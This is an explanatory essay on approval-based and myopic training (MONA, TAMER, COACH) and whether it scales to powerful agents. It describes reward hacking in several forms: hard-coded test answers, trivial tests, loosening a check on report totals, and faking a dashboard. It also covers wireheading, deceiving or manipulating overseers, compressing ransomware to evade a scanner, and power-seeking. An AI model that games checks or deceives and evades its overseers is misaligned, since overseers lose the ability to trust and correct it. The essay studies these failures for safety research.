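# Can approval-based training that waits for human feedback scale to powerful optimising agents?

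## What approval-based training is, and where it has to wait

In approval-based training, an overseer scores each of an AI agent's actions by how good it seems, usually before anyone knows what the action will lead to. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. The overseer may be a person, a team, or people working with the help of AI systems. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. Most reinforcement learning rewards results. Approval-based training instead rewards proposing sensible steps, in the hope that the agent will have little reason to learn strange or deceptive ones. The drawback is that someone has to review the steps, which takes time.

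### One agent, one long job

Suppose a company's nightly sales report has become slow, and an AI agent has to find out why and fix it. At each step, the agent might read a log file, run a test or rewrite a function, and it sees the result before it proposes the next step. Each step is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. In current agents, the policy is a large neural network, and training changes its weights. An *episode* is one attempt at the job, from start to finish.

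In *outcome-based training*, the reward comes from the result. The reward is 1 if the report now runs in ten minutes and its totals are right, and 0 otherwise. It arrives after perhaps a hundred steps, and the training algorithm has to work out which steps contributed to it. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) illustrate in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* with the question of which moves led to winning a game of Go. Algorithms solve it over many episodes by making steps that tend to come before success more likely. Nobody needs to understand why a step helps, which is helpful when the result is easy to check but dangerous when it isn't.

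With approval, the overseer scores each step the agent proposes. At step 12 the agent proposes to change how the report sorts its records. The overseer reads the proposal, considers whether it will help and what else it could break, and gives it 0.8. That score is the reward for step 12, whatever happens to the report afterwards. A good overseer also considers how a step will help later, so reading a log file early in the job deserves a high score, even though it repairs nothing, because the repair is hard without it. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) calls this kind of feedback evaluative, because it rates how well the agent is doing, whereas instructive feedback, such as a demonstration, shows the agent what to do. The agent can therefore propose a step the overseer would never have thought of, as long as the overseer can recognise it as a good one.

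Approval-based training shifts credit assignment from the algorithm to the overseer, who must judge what each step contributes to an unfinished job. Leike and colleagues regard this as a burden, and would rather have people judge outcomes and let the algorithm work out which actions produced them.

### Cheating in one step and in several

We accept the burden to avoid *reward hacking*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* distinguishes two kinds, and one of its test environments gives a clear example of each. An agent first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code to solve it, and earns reward according to how many of the tests the code passes.

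*Single-step* reward hacking is a single undesired action that earns a high score. For example, the agent might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. *Multi-step* reward hacking takes at least two steps to earn the high score, none of which would earn it alone. For example, the agent writes tests that are correct but far too easy, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then writes trivial code that passes them. An overseer who sees only the tests finds no errors in them, and the trivial code would have failed proper tests.

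Outcome-based training reinforces the easy tests because the code that follows passes them. Farquhar and colleagues propose reinforcing each step only by its own score, so that a later success doesn't reinforce the tests. This doesn't prevent the hard-coded answers, which the overseer has to catch by reading the code. How much the overseer misses also depends on the agent. A *strong optimiser*, meaning an agent that searches a very large range of actions for the highest-scoring ones, will find a flaw in the overseer's judgement that a weaker agent would never come across.

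### TAMER and COACH

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for training agents on live human evaluation. People watched an agent play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and pressed one key for praise and another for blame. The agent learned from these key presses to predict how its trainer would respond to any action, and it chose the action it expected the trainer to rate highest. It did not add up future praise, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered long-term effects when pressing a key.

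In Tetris, the human-trained agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game, when most other methods had cleared almost none. But a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies against the real score and breeds new ones from the best, cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better.

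MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, followed with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They first asked online participants to train a virtual dog whose movements the researchers had programmed in advance. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the same mediocre route earned an average of 9.8 from people who had just watched the dog behave badly, and −18.3 from people who had watched it take that route all along. People were grading improvement. COACH therefore reads feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action,

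A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the total to expect from carrying on as usual throughout. With this rule one of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the game world of Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels.

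MacGlashan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that when an algorithm treats human praise as points to add up over time, agents tend to fall into "positive reward cycles", loops of behaviour that keep earning praise. This resembles a mild form of multi-step reward hacking, and it appeared in agents with very little ability to search.

None of these agents paused for feedback. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and human feedback usually lags by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the robot took another 6 to 24 actions before feedback arrived. The algorithm matched each piece of feedback to a moment six decisions earlier. This works when people can judge an action at a glance. But a change to a company's reporting software takes minutes to judge, and the agent could take many more actions in that time.

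### Holding the action and holding the update

Approval-based training can wait for feedback at two points. The agent can *hold the action*, so if it proposes to rewrite the sorting function, the function stays unchanged until the overseer approves. Or the agent can act at once while the training process *holds the update*, leaving the policy's weights unchanged until the score arrives. Both are *blocking feedback*, but only holding the action protects the sales report. Holding the update keeps the policy from learning from unjudged behaviour, but it can't undo damage the action has already done.

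Outside training, some products already hold an agent's actions until a person approves them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on language models, lists approval before execution as one of three common patterns, along with review after execution and triggers that stop the agent only at a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user by default to approve every file write and every command. With that setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Approval also protects less when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a habit described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though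 most requests are probably for harmless commands.

Holding an agent's actions for human approval can prevent catastrophes during training, as an experiment with Atari games shows. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle in Pong into a forbidden zone. A classifier trained to imitate the person then took over. Other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked. In Pong, the blocked agent caused no catastrophes. The penalised agent never stopped entirely, because it kept forgetting the penalty and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. Both kinds of agent were also rewarded with ordinary game points, so this was not pure approval-based training, but the comparison isolates the effect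 of the block.

### What the wait costs

Suppose the agent repairing the sales report takes 30 seconds to produce a step and the overseer takes 10 minutes to review one. Without review, the agent finishes a hundred steps in 50 minutes. If it waits for review before every action, each step takes ten and a half minutes and the job takes 17.5 hours, 21 times as long. That assumes the overseer is always available. If the overseer works eight hours a day, the job runs into a third day.

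Hiring more reviewers would not speed up this agent's repair. Step 13 depends on the result of step 12, so the reviews have to happen one after another, and nineteen of twenty reviewers would sit idle. Those nineteen could review other agents, and the company would get twenty repairs in 17.5 hours, but no single repair would finish sooner. Larger steps would help, if the agent could plan ten moves at once and submit them together. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can still evaluate accurately, and warn that very long steps are hard to evaluate.

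If only the update waits for feedback, the agent finishes in 50 minutes, and twenty reviewers working alongside it have all hundred scores ready ten minutes later. Training still has to wait for the scores in every round, because it must update the policy before it can collect the next episodes with the new one. Ten minutes a round may be bearable, but Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or entire research projects. If each verdict took a week, a thousand successive updates would take nineteen years.

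Two other arrangements are meant to avoid the wait. In *sampled review*, the overseer sees a small random share of the actions. With late or *asynchronous feedback*, the overseer may score every action, but the agent and its training continue in the meantime, so the policy may have changed by the time a score arrives. For the hundred-step job, they compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Time for the agent to finish | Reviewing labour | What escapes review |
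|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every action | 17.5 hours | 16 h 40 min | Nothing takes effect without a review |
| Hold only the update | 50 minutes | 16 h 40 min | Every action takes effect first, but the policy learns only from scored ones |
| Review 1 step in 100 at random, and hold that one | About 1 hour on average | 10 minutes on average | 99 actions in 100 never get a review |
| Late feedback on every step | 50 minutes | 16 h 40 min | Every action takes effect first, and training moves on before the scores arrive |

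Reviewing a random 1% of steps cuts the labour a hundredfold, but any particular harmful step then has a 99% chance of going unreviewed. Delayed feedback eventually covers every step, but by the time the agent receives feedback on step 12, it has taken twenty more steps, some of which may depend on step 12.

Labour can grow faster than this table suggests. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time that their scheme needs as

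C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N the number of catastrophes that the classifier must see in order to learn, and ρ the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In Pong t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once an agent has learned to behave, however, catastrophes become rare and ρ rises to about 100,000. Starting from such an agent, the same lesson would take 110 days of watching. For a game with many rooms to explore, they put the figure at a year or more.

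The usual way to avoid the wait is to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a limited number of human judgements and then scores actions immediately, without a human. Its scores are only as good as its imitation of the people it learned from. Leike and colleagues recommend a reward model partly because human feedback on every interaction is "usually not practical". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods in which the agent does not have to wait for human feedback.

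### What "scalable" asks for

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, set a stricter test for scalability than whether a method still runs on larger models. If people can automate a task by any method, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it without using many more resources, and in a way that fits its operator's preferences. For example, if developers could build a system that would design a rocket because the rocket happened to serve some arbitrary goal, an approval-directed agent should be able to design the rocket too, without side effects that the operator would regret.

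The standard is therefore the best rival method, not human performance, and it rises with every improvement in outcome-based training. Leike and colleagues set much the same requirement, which they call "economical", because developers have an incentive to build less safe agents if safer ones cost more or perform worse.

The cost of reviewing depends largely on whether it happens in training or in use. An agent that holds every action for review in use takes the 17.5 hours on every job, whereas reviewing during training is paid for once. Ten thousand training episodes like the sales-report task would take ten million minutes of reviewing, or about 83 working years. If the finished agent then did ten million jobs, that would be one minute of reviewing per job. A large developer could afford this, but it could not recover the calendar time between successive updates, and adding reviewers does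 not make their judgement sound if the agent has learned what gets past them.

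## The case for judging actions before their effects are seen

Christiano's 2014 case for approval starts with how little the overseer has to do. He describes an agent that predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give each available action after thinking about the situation for a few hours. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Because it works from predictions, the overseer doesn't have to spend those hours on every action, but someone has to supply enough real ratings to make the predictions good.

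### Judging acts instead of futures

An agent that pursues a goal does whatever best serves the goal as written, including things its designers forgot to rule out. Suppose the company tells its agent only to make the sales report run in ten minutes with correct totals. The agent might do that by deleting ten years of old records or by taking computing power from the payroll system. To write a safe goal, the designers would have to judge every outcome the agent could bring about. Christiano thought that for a very powerful agent, this could mean evaluating the entire future of the universe. An overseer who approves actions only has to read the proposal to delete the records and give it a low score.

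The agent doesn't need to know precisely what the overseer wants, either. In *Act based agents*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano writes that even the "vaguest understanding" of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an agent killing them. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its user wants will still predict that the user wants it to ask what to do, without manipulation, and the answers will then correct its mistakes. Christiano pictures the right behaviour at the centre of a huge crater of good-enough behaviour, where an agent that lands anywhere inside eventually reaches the centre.

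He also expects an overseer's mistakes to do less damage than a designer's. If an apathetic overseer only glances at proposals before rating them, the agent's work becomes half-hearted, and people soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designers would change the goal if they found out. An approval-directed agent accepts a correction, or looks for flaws in its own design, whenever the overseer would rate that highly.

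The overseer's ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. If the overseer instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

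This safety limits the agent to actions that look good to both itself and the overseer. At chess, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. To address this, Christiano proposes improving the overseer along with the agent. The overseer can use other AI agents or delegate to trusted experts, and doesn't have to match the agent's speed. In Arbital's example, a person takes a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds, which may be acceptable for safety but is a long time to wait for a score.

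In 2014 Christiano described how an agent should make decisions, but he doubted that developers could produce such an agent by searching blindly through possible agents and keeping those that behaved well. He later changed his mind and concluded that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights, could probably produce one. This made approval a candidate training method.

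### Letting today's overseer judge the plan

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, explained in 2018 how approval might deal with deception. Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, retold the argument in 2026. It concerns *wireheading*, in which an agent gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score.

Demski's "easy problem of wireheading" arises when the score comes from software. An agent that tries to maximise the software's future output has an incentive to rewrite it to always give a high score. Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent evaluate its plans with the current scoring software. That software assigns no value to being rewritten, so a plan to rewrite it scores badly.

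The "hard problem of wireheading" arises when the score comes from a person. An agent that tries to maximise the person's eventual rating has a reason to deceive or manipulate them, and protecting the software doesn't prevent this. Approval-directed agents apply the same remedy to people by having the overseer judge the plan before it is carried out. For example, an agent might consider changing the company's dashboard so that the sales report always appears to finish in ten minutes. The overseer would be delighted with the dashboard next week, but gives the plan a low score today because they have not yet been deceived.

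Byrnes finds something similar in human pride. Someone who admires a very honest mentor might win the mentor's respect with a clever lie. But they can imagine what the mentor would think of their plan to lie, and if they take pride in their honesty, they drop the plan. Byrnes concludes that this arrangement is at least compatible with high intelligence, though he doubts that Christiano's methods would produce it in a powerful AI system.

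Demski's argument depends on the overseer seeing the plan accurately. A strong optimiser might find a description of the plan that deceives even today's overseer on first reading. Demski also left open whether to trust a learned model that stands in for the overseer, and how an agent of this kind could compete with agents that plan ahead.

### Small errors in approval and in reward

Rohin Shah, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended approval in a 2020 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo. He mainly argued that a small error in a reward for results can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring option, while a small error in approval rarely does. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power and nobody able to switch the agent off. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward therefore has a reason to seek all of these, which researchers call *convergent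 instrumental subgoals*. With approval, the agent has that reason only if the overseer thinks seeking them is right.

Shah's example was a boat-racing game from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which the agent drove in circles collecting rewards instead of racing. A person judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person assigning the rewards by hand would probably have stopped it too. The example therefore supports the narrower claim that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards to results. Shah cited the COACH experiments in support of this claim.

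Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would need many separate mistaken approvals. Suppose a plan to take over the company's systems needs ten steps that a good overseer would reject, and this overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that all ten get through is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but still about 10% if one false belief causes them all. Ngo thought the mistakes would be correlated, since the same overseer judges every step by where it seems to lead.

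Shah also assumed that the overseer would be more capable than the agent, probably with help from other AI systems. When the agent is more capable than its overseer, Shah did not expect training on immediate approval to produce the right behaviour much more reliably than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a large concession if the overseer is one person reading proposals, but a smaller one if AI assistance improves as fast as the agents do.

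### MONA, step by step

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, turned these ideas into a training objective, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is easiest to understand as two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning, which at each step t favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward for step t, the sum runs to the end of the episode, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The terms after r(t) give reinforcement learning much of its power, but they also lead to multi-step reward hacking.

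The first change is to make the optimisation *myopic*, which means keeping only

r(t).

This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Training no longer gives the agent a reason to set up a later hack, or to prepare for anything else. Reading a log file, for example, gets no reward because it only helps with later steps.

MONA restores the foresight by adding the overseer's judgement:

r(t) + approval(t).

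The overseer scores an action by how much it should help with the rest of the job, without seeing its results, so reading the log file can earn a good score again. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as moving the agent's foresight from the optimisation, which nobody controls directly, into the reward, which people design.

Suppose at step 12 the agent could either fix the sorting or loosen the automatic check on the report's totals. The overseer scores the fix at 0.8. It scores loosening the check at 0.5, since that might remove some false alarms. The job ends with a reward of 1 if the report passes its checks, which happens 60% of the time after the fix and always after the check is loosened. If we ignore discounting and all other scores are equal, the two kinds of training compare as follows.

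| Proposal at step 12 | Approval | Expected later reward | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the sorting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Loosen the check | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training reinforces the loose check. MONA reinforces the honest fix, even though the overseer never discovered that the loose check would let wrong totals through. The overseer only had to find the honest proposal more convincing. Scoring every step isn't enough if training still adds the scores together, as in what developers now often call *process supervision*, because the sum favours the loose check.

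However, the cheat has to look worse to the overseer. In the 2025 interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked what would happen if the overseer scored steps towards a cheat the same as legitimate steps. Lindner, one of MONA's designers, replied that training would then push the agent neither towards the cheat nor away from it, so the agent's behaviour would depend on its existing habits. He expects the scores to differ slightly in practice, because preparations for a hack usually look odd to someone thinking about the task.

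Designers can also let the agent look a limited distance ahead. With a horizon of M steps, the objective becomes the expected value of

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γᴹ r(t+M) + approval(t+M+1).

The agent's objective leaves out rewards beyond the horizon and uses approval in their place. Farquhar and colleagues describe increasing the horizon, M, as a gradual move from MONA to ordinary reinforcement learning. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks. However, they construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because an attractive second step leads into a trap. With longer horizons, rewards beyond the cut-off can also affect the agent's current choice indirectly, because they shape the later behaviour it expects of itself when making that choice.

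In theory, an agent trained this way can outperform the people it learns from. The approval for each action might reflect how well an expert would do by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which always takes the highest-scoring action then does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, and usually has room to do better. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, the agent's behaviour is optimal. But both proofs measure success by the specified reward, and the case for MONA assumes that this reward may be wrong. An overseer who perfectly forecast the reward for the sales report, and cared about nothing else, would approve of loosening the check. Filan points out that such approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA is therefore safer only if the overseer judges how a result comes about, and not only whether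 the reward will follow.

### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about which hacks MONA removes the incentive for. They draw a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. The diagram shows such an incentive when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a score that counts towards the action.

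In ordinary reinforcement learning, step 12 affects the next situation and, through it, every later one. Each situation affects its own reward, and all of these rewards count towards step 12, so the agent has a control incentive over every later situation and reward. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for step 12 count. The agent has an incentive to control those two scores and the immediate situation they depend on, but nothing from step 13 onwards, so it gains nothing at step 12 by making step 40 easier to fake.

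The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer rating step 12, for instance with a persuasive but false account of what the step will achieve. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They let the agent explain its proposals, which helps the overseer recognise good ideas, but they warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

The theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later events to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the report turns out before scoring step 12, such an arrow exists and the agent again has a reason to arrange what the overseer will see. Multi-step hacking returned in one of the team's experiments when approval depended on outcomes. But the diagram doesn't limit how long the overseer may think, so a score for step 12 could arrive a month later without restoring the incentive, as long as the overseer ignored everything that happened after step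 12. MONA requires a judgement independent of the results, and blocking feedback is only one way to get it.

### Confining the agent instead of catching it

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails once agents find hacks that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight tries to widen that area with methods that help overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. MONA instead removes the training incentive to use strategies outside it. The agent can still surprise people while staying within that area, by working faster than they could or by proposing something new and explaining why it should work.

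The researchers give the example of an agent that learns to make money by emailing people ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalise the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, even if nobody has thought of the trick, because no overseer has a reason to prefer it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

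Two more recent papers support the worry about penalties. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains 10 points and getting caught loses 50, breaking it raises the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. More training can make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also warns that penalties can teach a model to hack in ways a monitor can't detect.

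Neither work tests approval, and Hu and Ward's team offers a rival solution. They confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this can prevent even hacks that the monitors miss. If it also works in large models, developers could avoid some of the problems with penalties without waiting for an overseer to judge each step in advance.

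The argument for confinement also assumes, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, that people can judge single actions more easily than long plans and that single-step hacks usually do less harm than multi-step ones. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and less opportunity to reach situations that no human has seen. Designers can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Lindner told Filan that the best choice is the largest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. A strongly superhuman agent might need much shorter steps, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short. Shorter steps require more judgements for the same job, so the method may be slowest for the agents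 where it is most needed.

### What the designers concede

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as an assistant earning reward by flattering its user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues expect designers to combine MONA with better oversight of individual steps, which makes Shah's assumption of a capable overseer important again.

MONA also can't guarantee that an agent has no harmful long-term plans. The theorem describes what MONA training rewards, but an agent may have acquired goals elsewhere, such as in an earlier stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues worry that such an agent could reason about its own situation and choose a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. Even without such goals, the path that looks best to the overseer at every step might happen to lead to a reward hack. The researchers consider such an accident much less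 likely than a hack that training searches for, but they have no proof that it won't happen.

The third concession is that performance will probably suffer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as move 37, that baffled experts but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move hard or impossible to learn, because its value surprised people. Filan is less sure, since the commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it, and a top player might have rated it highly. Lindner agrees that a team of experts debating the move might have approved of it. Lindner also finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to invent one, and expects approval-based training to produce agents well beyond human level in some areas, though perhaps not as capable as the best that outcome-based training could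 produce.

Little evidence exists yet on the size of the loss. In the team's coding experiment, MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, but the researchers had designed the task to have a flawed reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval with a learned model in a small grid game and saw no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The training runs were very short, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

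Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to train the systems of the time with MONA. Reward hacking was still limited and usually fixable, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They wanted researchers to study the method before anyone needed it.

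The advice has not visibly changed. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA as an alternative strategy their team has explored, but mention neither new advice nor any use of MONA in Google's products. Most of the team's work on helping overseers now goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. OpenAI reports responding differently to incidents with a long-running model in 2026, by pausing internal use and rebuilding its safeguards around monitoring whole sequences of actions. Lindner told Filan that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The distinctive part of MONA matters only for agents that take many steps.

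However, the reasons for the 2025 advice have weakened. Baum begins from the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. After such an attack, it is harder to argue that the harm from misbehaving agents is still limited. The incident doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack, or that the loss of performance from using MONA would have been acceptable.

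## The case that this training gives up too much

Shah's 2020 debate with Ngo began with an essay in which Ngo argued against myopic training. Ngo thought it would make capable agents much harder to train, and he saw no clear gain in safety to justify the added difficulty.

### Foreseeing what could be observed

Suppose an agent sends an email for its user, and nobody can yet tell whether it was good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give it a reward of 0 and wait. When the reply arrives, the overseer scores that later step, and the training algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. Myopic training passes nothing back, so the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. Ngo similarly points out that a speech is easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and a business idea after someone has tried it.

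The overseer therefore has to understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to learn. Ngo concludes that the overseer must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. His example is AlphaGo, whose designers only needed a rule for deciding who had won. He thinks AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rewarding it.

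Shah replied that either the agent or the overseer has to predict long-term effects in any case, because no developer can wait a hundred years to score one action. Developers can't yet trust an agent to choose actions based on what people consider good. But he conceded that using approval is a significant handicap wherever people can specify the right reward.

Ngo made concessions too. He accepted that agents that plan over years or decades will need feedback based partly on predictions, whatever the training method. He also said that his argument is weaker for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories, and that he would think better of myopic training if algorithms turn out to be bad at assigning credit over long periods.

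These concessions leave his argument strongest for jobs whose results arrive within minutes or weeks. The agent can rerun the slow sales report, for example, to see whether it has become faster. Ngo expected almost all outcome-based training to happen in simulation, where an agent can easily follow a plan to its end. He also considered a compromise called semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches the whole episode before scoring each action, though this makes the overseer easier to manipulate.

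### A matching reward for every approval score

Ngo also doubted that approval differs from reward as much as its defenders suppose. Let M(s, a) be the approval that action a receives in situation s. For any M, there is a reward R that leads an ordinary far-sighted agent to prefer exactly the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor. The formula comes from a standard equation in which the value of an action, under the best possible play, equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Ngo replaces these values with M and solves for the reward.

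Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent repairing the sales report has two steps left. It can start by reading the log or by deleting old records.

| Step | Approval M | Best approval available next | Matching reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01 |
| Then fix the sorting | 0.9 | None, the job ends | 0.9 |
| Delete old records | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.43 |
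| Then restore them from backup | 0.7 | None, the job ends | 0.7 |

A far-sighted agent gets −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 if it reads the log and fixes the sorting, and −0.43 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.2 if it deletes the records and restores them. These totals equal the approval scores for the first step of each option, so training on R and myopic training on M favour the same choice.

If the overseer scores each action by how much reward it will eventually bring, the myopic agent does best by working out which actions lead to that reward, which may take long-range planning. Myopic training therefore needn't produce an agent that thinks only about its next step. Shah agreed, and said he had never counted short-sighted thinking among the main benefits of this training.

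Shah accepted the formula but asked why anyone would use it. Good approval scores already measure how much each step contributes. Converting them into rewards discards that information, so the agent has to work it out again. Shah's argument was about which scores people can give, and the table shows why this matters. A reviewer could easily decide that reading the log deserves 0.8, but nobody would think of giving it −0.01.

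Turner objected that the equivalence proves too much. Even if every action is scored at random, some reward makes the resulting behaviour optimal, yet an agent following random scores has no particular reason to seek power. He concluded that any argument about approval has to take into account how the overseer decides what to approve.

Ngo limits the formula to cases where the agent can't interfere with its training. If the agent could raise its own score at step 40, ordinary training would teach it to work towards that opportunity from earlier steps, while myopic training would at most teach it to interfere once it got there. He didn't think this difference mattered much in practice, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code. An agent that does rewrite it probably already wanted to, and developers need to prevent it from developing that desire.

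Later that year Ngo nevertheless co-authored a paper on using approval to prevent tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent take one action while the overseer scores another, chosen independently. An action that corrupts the feedback then can't systematically raise its own score. The paper shows that this removes the incentive to tamper for a broad class of corruptions, and that it can work in complex 3D environments. The method still needs an overseer who can give good approval, which Ngo's other arguments call into question.

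### The novel written a paragraph at a time

Ngo's central argument is that an overseer who can train a capable agent has to imagine what the agent will do next, and may be manipulated by what they imagine. In his example, an agent learns to write best-selling novels. The overseer scores one paragraph at a time, hoping that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the novel, including the propaganda. The propaganda sways the overseer slightly, so they give the opening a slightly higher score, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate its overseer.

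Ngo argues that if the overseer predicts that propaganda is coming without working out what it will say, the overseer can't tell whether the propaganda is part of what makes the novel sell. A prediction too vague to contain any propaganda would also be too vague for the overseer to reward plans that depend on details. Ngo imagines an agent building a rocket, whose overseer has to approve particular nuts and bolts months before the rocket needs them. He allows that a vague prediction might prevent manipulation without preventing ordinary plans, but thinks this unlikely because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

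The rocket seems to me an easier case than the novel. The agent could submit the rocket's design first, and the overseer could check each bolt against it without predicting what else the agent will do. A novel has no such design, because its value depends on the words themselves.

Shah denied that approving an action always means predicting and evaluating its results. He pointed out that most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and that they probably don't reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo was thinking of agents that invent new strategies. People have no habits to apply to a strategy they have never seen, so he expected the overseer to estimate its consequences instead, which would be harder than waiting to see them.

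They also discussed an agent that collects berries. Ngo argued that if the overseer approves of actions that should bring in more berries, the agent learns to seek power, because power helps it get berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who can notice this could just as well penalise it in an ordinary reward. He granted that myopic training forces the overseer to keep paying attention, but doubted that anyone would give up so much for that reason.

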